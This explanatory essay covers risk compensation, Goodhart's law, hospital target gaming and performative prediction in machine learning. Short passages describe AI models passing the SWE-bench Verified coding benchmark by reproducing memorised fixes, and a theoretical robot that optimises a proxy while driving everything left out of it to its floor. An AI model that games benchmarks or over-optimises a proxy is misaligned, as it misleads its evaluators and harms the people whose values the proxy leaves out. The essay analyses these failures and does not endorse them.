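The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of *risk homeostasis* holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a road or a car becomes safer, they take more risks until the danger feels the same as before. Safety measures would then have no lasting effect on the accident rate unless they lowered the target. Wilde's theory therefore predicts an offset share of 1 for almost every engineering improvement.

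In the debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), Wilde cites countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first, because drivers expected the change to be dangerous and took more care. They rose again once people realised that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This is good evidence that drivers respond to the risk they perceive, but weaker evidence that they return to a fixed target level of risk, since accidents would also go back to normal if people merely stopped worrying about an unfamiliar rule.

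O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject Wilde's claim that research on road safety has validated his theory. The long decline in road deaths is hard to reconcile with it. In Britain, deaths per kilometre driven have fallen substantially since the Second World War. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, which could stay constant while deaths per kilometre fell if people drove faster, but speeds have not risen nearly enough to account for the decline.

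He could also say that the target has fallen as people have come to value their lives more. Unless somebody can measure the target separately from the accident rate, that reply makes the theory compatible with any result. Peltzman's version is easier to test because it allows the response to be large, small or absent.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and Ohio

Anti-lock brakes, or ABS, stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. ABS was uncommon in the early 1980s, which allowed researchers in Munich to run a trial with taxi drivers. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS, to prevent cautious drivers from skewing the results by choosing the safer cars. The researchers recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, then studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

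The taxis with ABS had no fewer accidents than the others. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers' account of the trial, identifies six ways in which drivers compensated. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated what ABS could do in certain conditions. The gap between the two sets of data makes it hard to link these habits to particular accidents, but the trial is still some of the strongest evidence for risk compensation on ordinary roads.

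American crash records from the 1990s seemed to show a similar pattern. One analysis found that cars with ABS had 24 per cent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up a research programme to find out why, and suspected that drivers with ABS were going faster.

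Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people cars fitted with recording equipment for two months, one with ABS and one without. The type of brake made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or lane changes. The equipment detected the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so it was sensitive enough to detect at least some changes in driving. In another part of the programme, researchers in Ohio measured the speeds of passing cars with a laser and used their licence plates to identify those with ABS. The cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

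In an earlier experiment on a closed track, by contrast, drivers who had heard about the benefits of ABS and practised emergency stops with it drove faster than those with ordinary brakes. Few people on public roads have had such a lesson. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 65 per cent of drivers with ABS had not been taught its benefits, and 18 per cent of all drivers did not know whether their car had it. When researchers pushed a foam car into the path of drivers on a dry test track, 69 per cent braked too gently to activate ABS or lock the wheels.

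The Munich and Ohio results may differ because a taxi driver who spends all day in the same car has far more chances to learn what its brakes can do, and more to gain from a quicker trip. The American tests also recorded speed and distance better than attention, and the Munich researchers reported that drivers became less attentive, among other changes.

By 2000, newer data linked ABS to fewer crashes of almost every type, including those in which a car ran off the road, but not to fewer side impacts. NHTSA never found a clear cause for the puzzling pattern in earlier crash records, whether in the drivers or the brakes.

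### Seat belts

A seat belt protects the person wearing it but not pedestrians or cyclists, so researchers can separate its protective effect from its effect on how people drive. If belts make people drive less carefully, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should be higher where more drivers wear them.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this in annual records of belt use and deaths across the United States. During the years they studied, every state except New Hampshire passed a seat-belt law, at different times. Comparing deaths directly with belt use would have been misleading, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. They allowed for this and found that belts reduced total road deaths, with no significant sign of drivers compensating.

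The reduction was clearly smaller than NHTSA had predicted. The shortfall alone is consistent with risk compensation, but compensation should also have increased deaths among people outside the cars. Another possible explanation is that the most reckless drivers, who had the most to gain from wearing a belt, were the last to obey the law.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced the original finding that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6 per cent between 1983 and 1997. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and change over time. In this updated analysis, laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced these deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. FORRT's atlas of repeated studies lists the work as a successful replication in its entry *The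 Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

### What drivers notice, and what they gain

People can only respond to protection they know about. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with a shatterproof windscreen, which does not. Drivers have no reason to think about the windscreen because it doesn't change how the car feels until something hits the glass.

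People can notice a safety measure without taking more risks in response. They put on seat belts at the start of every trip, yet there is little sign that they drive more dangerously as a result. A belt makes a crash easier to survive, but the driver still faces pain, repair bills and perhaps a court case, and an ordinary commuter saves only a few minutes by speeding.

Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed, because it wins races. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average from 1963 to 1973. The response was larger for changes that made an accident less likely to be fatal. That makes sense because someone else pays for the wrecked car and the driver's main concern is survival.

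### Cars that help with the driving

Driver-assistance systems meet both conditions. Drivers can see the car holding its lane and keeping its distance, and can use the freed attention to read a message or daydream. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* notes that there are so far only individual studies of how drivers adapt to partial automation. It cites four-week trials on motorway-type roads in which drivers became more likely, from week to week, to get distracted or take their hands off the wheel while the system was on. Those cars had 2017 systems, and newer systems often monitor the driver differently.

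A short trial would have underestimated this response, because drivers need time to learn that the system usually works. They may also learn to trust it too much. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with 103 Tesla drivers. Some described taking their eyes off the road or using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, while others said they drove less aggressively with it on. Some also reported changes in how much they travelled, so the system can affect traffic as well as safety. The interviews show how drivers adapt, but not how common these adaptations are or whether they cause more crashes.

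Evidence on speed is harder to interpret. The Autopian's *Having driver assistance tech in your car probably causes you to speed* reports MIT research linking these systems to faster driving. But drivers tend to switch on cruise control on clear roads, where they would probably drive faster anyway.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* avoids that problem by comparing cars with and without a system. It used a year of national records from Israel on three safety systems, and found more speeding tickets among drivers whose cars had the systems, but only if those drivers also had parking tickets. The researchers conclude that people who already tend to break rules adapt the most. But people who drive a lot have more chances to get both kinds of ticket, and may be more willing to pay for a well-equipped car. Following the same drivers before and after they got the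 systems would help separate these explanations.

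## When people respond to the measure itself

People sometimes change their behaviour only because someone is measuring the result. A hospital manager who could lose her job over a waiting-time figure has a reason to improve that figure, whether or not patients see a doctor sooner. By contrast, drivers who speed up because they trust their brakes would do so even if nobody counted their crashes.

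People usually call this Goodhart's law, but the name now covers several claims with different mechanisms.

### Goodhart and the banks

After the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold in cash and bank deposits. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used his result to argue for ending its direct limits on lending. If the relationship held, officials could control the money supply by changing interest rates.

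The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship implied, and interest rates reached 13 per cent. Goodhart thinks the reform was a large part of the reason. Banks now competed for deposits by offering much better rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back in a bank. Narrow money, which officials were not using as their main guide, stayed predictable. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen.

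Goodhart joked about this in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The abstract in the reprint (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*) describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The banks were competing under new rules, not trying to mislead anyone, and the relationship had depended on the old rules. A later episode looks more like evasion. At the end of 1973 the Bank limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits with a control nicknamed the "corset". It worked rather well at first, but when officials brought it back in 1976, banks were better prepared to move business into forms that it did not cover. When the government removed it in 1980, the business came back. Goodhart and his colleagues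 had forecast that broad money would rise by a little over 2 per cent in June, but it rose by nearly 5 per cent.

### Campbell and the classroom

The American social scientist Donald Campbell was interested in people who have a stake in a metric. His law holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell seems to have noticed the problem before Goodhart did.

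In Manheim's example, a teacher sees that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for the number of questions asked. Pupils then ask questions that waste lesson time. The teacher's count can be accurate, so checking it more carefully would not help. A pupil who bribed a classmate to add to the tally would also make the count inaccurate.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about a measure that becomes a target, is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It does not distinguish cheating from responses that break no rules, although the two need different remedies. An auditor might have caught the pupil's bribe, but would have found nothing wrong with the deposits that British banks reported in 1973.

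### Lucas and the forecast

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas made a related point about forecasting, which economists call the *Lucas critique*. As Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, statistics gathered under one policy cannot predict what will happen under another if people's behaviour depends on the policy in force.

Suppose workers agree their wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, so firms hire more people. In this example, unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation.

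Suppose inflation has varied unpredictably around 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects 2 per cent. A statistician finds that over this period unemployment has been exactly 7 per cent minus half the inflation rate. The government concludes that inflation of 6 per cent would reduce unemployment to 4 per cent.

| Policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast unemployment | Actual unemployment |
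|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, low year | 0% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Old, average year | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Old, high year | 4% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| New, first year | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| New, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The policy works for a year. Then workers ask for wages that allow for 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment returns to where it started. The offset share is 1, and the country also has higher inflation. If the government now brought inflation back to 2 per cent without warning, unemployment would rise to 8 per cent.

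Nobody in this example games a statistic or even cares about one. The statistician mistakenly left out expectations, which did not vary under the old policy and so could not show up in the data. British road planners made a similar mistake when they assumed that widening a road would not change its traffic.

Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because Lucas offered a solution, which is to forecast from a relationship that already includes people's reactions. In the example, the rule that unemployment depends on unexpected inflation holds in every row of the table. But to use it, a forecaster has to know how people form their expectations and how quickly they change them.

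### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into four types, two of which need no response from anyone.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a city tries new signal timings at many junctions, and its measurement errors vary as much as the true improvements do. If both follow a bell curve, a junction that scores ten seconds better than average is only about five seconds better, and the rest of its score is luck. Every imperfect metric has this problem, though choosing the top scorers is still better than choosing at random.

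*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which the metric was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A model fitted to ordinary winds would then misjudge the damage from a storm.

*Causal* failure occurs when the regulator's action changes or bypasses the link between metric and goal. A company that builds many windmills in a windy area can slow the wind enough to invalidate its forecasts. This feedback loop is physical and involves no change in anyone else's behaviour. Other cases involve no feedback loop, as when a teacher raises her pupils' grades directly and makes them useless as a measure of learning.

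Steele's illustration of Goodhart's law is probably a causal failure too. In the example, wedding ring sales might predict births about a year later, so a government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. But births never depended on rings, so the policy was bound to fail however people responded.

*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Even without a reward, someone who knows how a regulator will choose can influence which options look best, as loan applicants do when they adjust their finances to suit a credit-scoring model.

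| Variant | Why the metric and the goal separate | Is there a feedback loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores include luck | No |
| Extremal | The relationship differs at extreme values | No |
| Causal | The intervention changes or bypasses the link | Sometimes |
| Adversarial | Other people act on what they know about the metric | Yes |

The distinction affects what a designer should do next. Measuring the winning junctions again would show that luck had raised their scores, but counting the dead cobras again would not discourage people from breeding more. Several types can also occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally described.

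### Waiting times in England

Around 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services in England. Waiting times counted heavily, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how managers responded.

Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. In some services, the number of calls recorded at each response time spiked at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after it. If crews had only become faster, these numbers should still have formed a fairly smooth curve.

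Suppose a smooth curve implies 100 ambulance arrivals in the half-minute before the eight-minute limit and 90 in the half-minute after it, but the records show 150 and 40. About 50 arrivals have moved from just after the limit to just before it. The figures alone cannot show whether crews hurried to those calls or somebody changed the times. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

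Services could also improve their results by changing when they started the clock or which calls they classed as most urgent. The share of emergency calls in the top category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent across services. Some of that variation may have come from honest disagreement about a vague definition, but the variation made comparisons between services unreliable.

Hospital emergency departments had a target for patients to leave or be admitted within four hours. Departures bunched just before the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, since the clock started only when the patient came in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when officials measured performance.

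The worst reported harm was to patients the target did not cover. Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new appointments partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and at least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years as a result. Even accurate figures for new patients would not have shown this harm.

Yet many patients did wait less. The share who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in the spring of 2004. Gaming might explain part of this fall, so comparisons and outcomes that managers could not easily manipulate provide better evidence.

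*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime. It found that waits fell in England relative to Scotland, with no apparent decline in other aspects of care. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for several kinds of harm from the four-hour target. It found large improvements in waiting, without the harm that critics had predicted.

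Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching to work out which patients the four-hour target affected. Those patients spent about 20 minutes less in the department, and their death rate was about 14 per cent lower. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, some of them probably just to meet the target. The result for deaths is persuasive because managers can manipulate waiting times much more easily than deaths. It is still an estimate that depends on how well the researchers reconstructed what would have happened without the target.

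So the targets led to both cheating and better care, and it takes evidence to tell how much of each. Suppose a service's recorded success rate rises from 60 to 76 per cent, and an audit finds that altered times account for 4 of those 16 points. Three-quarters of the reported gain is then real, and if falsified records are the only problem, the target has still done some good. But an audit of response times would miss any harm to patients like those in Bristol.

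### A coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a fix for each one, and automated tests check whether it works. Developers used the scores to compare their models until OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes two faults.

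The training data for leading models included some of the benchmark's problems, so the models could score well by reproducing memorised answers. This is a feedback loop to the extent that the benchmark's popularity spread its problems and solutions across the web, where developers gathered text to train the next models. Some exposure would have happened anyway, because the software projects used in the benchmark were public from the start.

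The other fault was in the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. These tests would have been wrong even if no developer had tried to raise a score, so the fault is ordinary measurement error.

Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves problems correctly but differently from the original fix, while exposure raises the score of a model that remembers that fix. The two faults may also interact. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that has memorised it will pass where a more capable model fails. Repairing the tests would remove that advantage, but the problems would still be familiar to the model.

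### Does optimising a proxy have to end badly?

A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody can fully write down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which pursuing any fixed proxy eventually does unlimited harm.

Their model has a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy is as high as it can go.

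If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That result does not prove that the person is worse off. To prove unlimited harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition they call *compactness*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of value the person might name. The lowest possible value of at least one missing attribute must also be low enough for the damage to outweigh the gains.

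The model's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement and raises them together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

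An observer who stopped watching at 20 would have called the system a success. But the harm in this example is limited, because optimisation won't push diversity below zero. The constraint uses squares, so a negative value would use up resources instead of freeing them.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) bluntly summarised its theorem as meaning, roughly speaking, that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily poorly if it can reach an arbitrarily poor area. The meta-review was more positive than negative, but included doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

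In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. The paper's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose sum is the true value. Neither can fall below zero, and the available resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimising it ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero.

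| Starting point (x, y) | Value at the start | Value after optimising x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but optimising the proxy does harm only in the first. In the second, beauty reaches its minimum before the losses outweigh the gains. Neth concludes that compactness does not guarantee that optimisation leaves anyone worse off.

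The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth rescales the true value to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than others. Compactness then fails, but optimising happiness still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state. A condition that depends on the choice of scale does not seem to capture the cause of the harm.

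He instead proposes *actual balance*, which requires that some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its floor, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. When this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy will leave things worse than they are now. The condition correctly holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

Neth's condition makes the dispute easier to test because it focuses on the starting point. A badly run hospital may be able to shorten its queues by removing waste, without taking anything from other patients, but a well-run one has less waste to remove and so reaches the painful trade-offs sooner. Thresholds also matter, because the robot in the model never stops optimising, whereas a manager who has met a four-hour target has little reason to aim for three.

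Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm within their model. If the robot leaves every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy matches the person's values for the others, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A person can instead keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than the person can react. Neth objects that revising the proxy this way requires knowing how much each attribute matters in each new state, and people use proxies because they usually can't measure that.

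Neither version of the model includes people who respond strategically, so neither can represent an ambulance service that alters its records. Both versions fit the eye hospital better, because it took appointments from patients the target did not cover. Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse, a modest safeguard that depends on someone looking beyond the metric. In Bristol, reports of clinical incidents revealed the harm while the figures for new appointments met their target.

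## Models that change the data they learn from

Predictions can change the outcomes they describe, even when nobody is trying to influence a score. A bank whose model predicts that an applicant will default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make her more likely to default. If she does default and the bank trains a new model on its records, her default will look like evidence that the old model was right. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce their subject in *Performative Prediction*. Prediction is performative when deploying a model changes the data it will later be judged on.

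Goodhart's law covers some of these cases, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect can happen without manipulation, as when drivers jam a road because a navigation app recommended it. The effect can also be intentional. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them, and each pupil who graduates as a result makes the forecast less accurate.

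### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because people would act on a published forecast and change the outcome. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, made in 1954.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts election turnout, and a high forecast persuades some people that their vote isn't needed, so that turnout is 90 per cent minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to a turnout of 50 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent comes true. Some forecast must come true whenever turnout has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes. The forecast minus the turnout is at most zero when the forecast is zero and at least zero when the forecast is 100 per cent, so it must equal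 zero at some forecast in that range.

That argument concerns a single number, but a machine-learning model makes predictions for many people at once, often from a formula too simple to be right about all of them. The model may therefore be unable to make every forecast come true, and a model that fits the data it produces is not necessarily the most accurate one available.

### Stable and optimal models

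Perdomo and colleagues start with the *distribution map*, a rule that matches each possible model to the data that would result from deploying it. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its deployment produces. A bank normally doesn't know the distribution map, because it sees data only from the models it has used.

Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If everyone paid the same interest, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay. The bank's model forecasts a repayment rate of 50 + t per cent for A and 50 − t per cent for B, where t is the only number the bank can adjust. As t rises, the bank charges A less interest and B more. The difference in interest raises A's repayment rate by 0.375t percentage points and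 lowers B's by the same amount.

The bank's first records come from a time when everyone paid the same interest, so it sets t to 10. Cheaper loans then raise A's repayment rate to 63.75 per cent. The bank retrains its model and sets t to 13.75, which changes the interest rates again. After a few more rounds of retraining, t settles at 16. At that point, the model forecasts that 66 per cent of A will repay, and 66 per cent do. This model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would have a lower error on the data this one produces.

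| t | Forecast for A | A's actual repayment rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 10 (first model) | 60% | 63.75% | 0.233 |
| 16 (stable) | 66% | 66% | 0.224 |
| 40 (optimal) | 90% | 75% | 0.210 |

The error here is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, even though it forecasts 90 per cent for a group in which only 75 per cent repay. Extreme interest rates push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes outcomes more predictable and so reduces the squared error. This harms group B, where only 25 per cent of members now repay. The model is optimal only by this metric, and a bank that cares about its borrowers might well prefer a less accurate one.

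In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, one group starts μ above one half and the other μ below, and each unit of t moves the outcome by ε. The stable value of t is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.375, the stable value is 0.16 and the optimal value is 0.4. For this μ, the two values would be equal only if ε were zero.

The bank could not find the optimal model from its existing records. On the data from the stable model, raising t to 40 would increase the error from 0.224 to 0.282. The error falls to 0.210 only after the new interest rates have changed who repays. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (fitting the data as they are) from *steering* (moving the data to where prediction is easier). Raising t to 40 adds 0.058 to the error through learning and removes 0.072 through steering.

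Retraining also moves the forecast away from the optimum. With t at 40, 75 per cent of A repay in the available records, and on those records a forecast of 75 per cent would cut the error from 0.210 to 0.188. But when the bank deploys this forecast, A's repayment rate drops to about 69 per cent and the error rises to 0.216, an offset share of 1.25.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

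ε < γ / β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most they can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The paper measures this shift by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one set of data into the other. The constant β describes how strongly the slope of the error responds when a data point moves. When β is large, a small shift in the data can require a very different model. The constant γ describes how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, a shift in the data moves that lowest point only slightly.

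Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which acts as the loop gain. In the loan example, β and γ are both 2 and the loop gain is 0.375. If the bank starts with t at 0, t is 16 away from its stable value, and successive rounds of retraining reduce that distance to 6, 2.25 and 0.84.

If any part of the condition fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case where retraining never settles. Their result also requires the error to curve upwards everywhere. Without that, retraining can swing back and forth for ever, even when the data barely change in response to the model.

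A forecast can settle on an accurate value even when people's reactions to it push the outcome the other way. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of an app that forecasts travel times. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, and rain would add 12 if drivers ignored the forecast. For each minute the forecast rises above 30, enough drivers stay away to shorten the rainy-day trip by half a minute. A forecast of 42 minutes therefore leads to a trip of 36. The app then forecasts 36 for the next rainy day, and the trip takes 39. If the app keeps using the latest rainy-day time as its next forecast, the following trips take 37.5 and 38.25 minutes, and the forecast approaches 38.

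At that point, the drivers' response has removed a third of the 12-minute delay. This fraction is g/(1 + g) with g = 0.5, the same formula as for the widened road. The stable forecast is also optimal in this case, because its error is already zero.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also studied how often engineers should release an updated model. In their experiments, releasing one after every new observation generally worked better when the model's effect on the data was weak, while collecting a batch of observations before each release worked better when the effect was strong.

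### A stable model can be the worst available

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal parameters differ by at most

2L<sub>z</sub>ε / γ

where L<sub>z</sub> is the most the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. This is reassuring only when the number is small. In the loan example, L<sub>z</sub> is 1 if the forecasts stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so the bound allows a gap of 37.5 points in t. The true gap is 24, and t can only range from 0 to 50, so the guarantee rules out very little.

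*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can even have the highest possible performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. The paper's example is abstract, but the same equations could describe a bus company that owns 64 buses. More frequent service attracts more passengers, so each bus's daily takings are £7.50 times the number of buses in service. The fleet's daily running costs are £5 times the square of that number. Each year the company's software chooses the fleet size that would be most profitable if takings per bus stayed the same.

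| Buses now | Profit now | Fleet the software picks | Profit it forecasts | Profit after passengers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | £10,240 | 48 | £11,520 | £5,760 |
| 48 | £5,760 | 36 | £6,480 | £3,240 |
| 36 | £3,240 | 27 | £3,645 | £1,823 |

The only stable fleet size is zero buses, which is also the least profitable. Retraining reaches it because the loop gain is 0.75, below the limit of 1 for convergence. In this example, the stable model is the worst one whenever the loop gain is above 0.5, so retraining is guaranteed to converge to the worst model for any gain between 0.5 and 1.

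The warning signs appear before the process settles. In the first year the company expects to make £11,520 and makes half that, which should prompt somebody to ask why. As the fleet shrinks towards zero, so do the forecasts and the results, and the discrepancy disappears.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Engineers can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether retraining on those data changes it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to check, because it involves comparing every possible model, each on the data that it alone would produce. An audit of how well a model fits its latest data therefore tests only its stability, and the bus company's last model would pass.

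### Thresholds and models that never settle

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that this assumption often fails in practice, because people act when a prediction crosses a threshold. They cite a 2025 study of Wisconsin's public schools, where staff give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. According to Farina and Perdomo, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

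A jump like this is good field evidence that a prediction changed the outcome, because pupils just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar. It does not show that retraining on the results made anything worse, and the jump could be too small to affect the model much.

Doctors use similar thresholds to decide whom to treat. Suppose a treatment cuts the rate of a complication in a group of patients from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 25 per cent. The first model predicts a 40 per cent risk, so doctors treat everyone in the group and 10 per cent develop the complication. After retraining on these records, the model predicts a 10 per cent risk, so doctors stop the treatment and the rate returns to 40 per cent.

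No stable model exists here, because every prediction of 25 per cent or more leads to a rate of 10 per cent, and every lower prediction leads to a rate of 40 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

Recording who had the treatment would let a model estimate the risk with and without it. For loans, Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest predicting default at a given interest rate.

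Farina and Perdomo prove that a form of stability is always possible if the institution can switch at random between several models. The collection of models that any *no-regret* algorithm produces is stable as a whole, however people respond to the predictions. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average error over time gets arbitrarily close to that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. Gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning, can have this property.

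In the medical example, small adjustments would keep the prediction fluctuating around 25 per cent. If the hospital predicts 24 per cent half the time and 26 per cent the other half, a quarter of patients in the combined records have complications. On those same records, a constant prediction of 25 per cent would have reduced the average squared error only from 0.191 to 0.188, so the mixture is very nearly stable.

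This outcome is also bad for patients, because half of them go without a treatment that works. A fixed prediction of 25 per cent would have led to everyone being treated, with an error of 0.113 and complications in only 10 per cent of patients. The theorem guarantees that the model will settle, but not that the result will be good for anyone.

Deploying each new model also takes time and money. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε here stands for the remaining instability. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas with the earlier approach the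 number can grow a hundredfold or more.

There is also a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case when the required accuracy is high. The result is therefore most useful for small models such as credit scores, because a model with millions of parameters could need millions of deployments, which no platform could carry out. When the loop gain is 1 or less, the institution can average the parameters of the mixture and use the resulting single model.

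### Which signals retraining comes to favour

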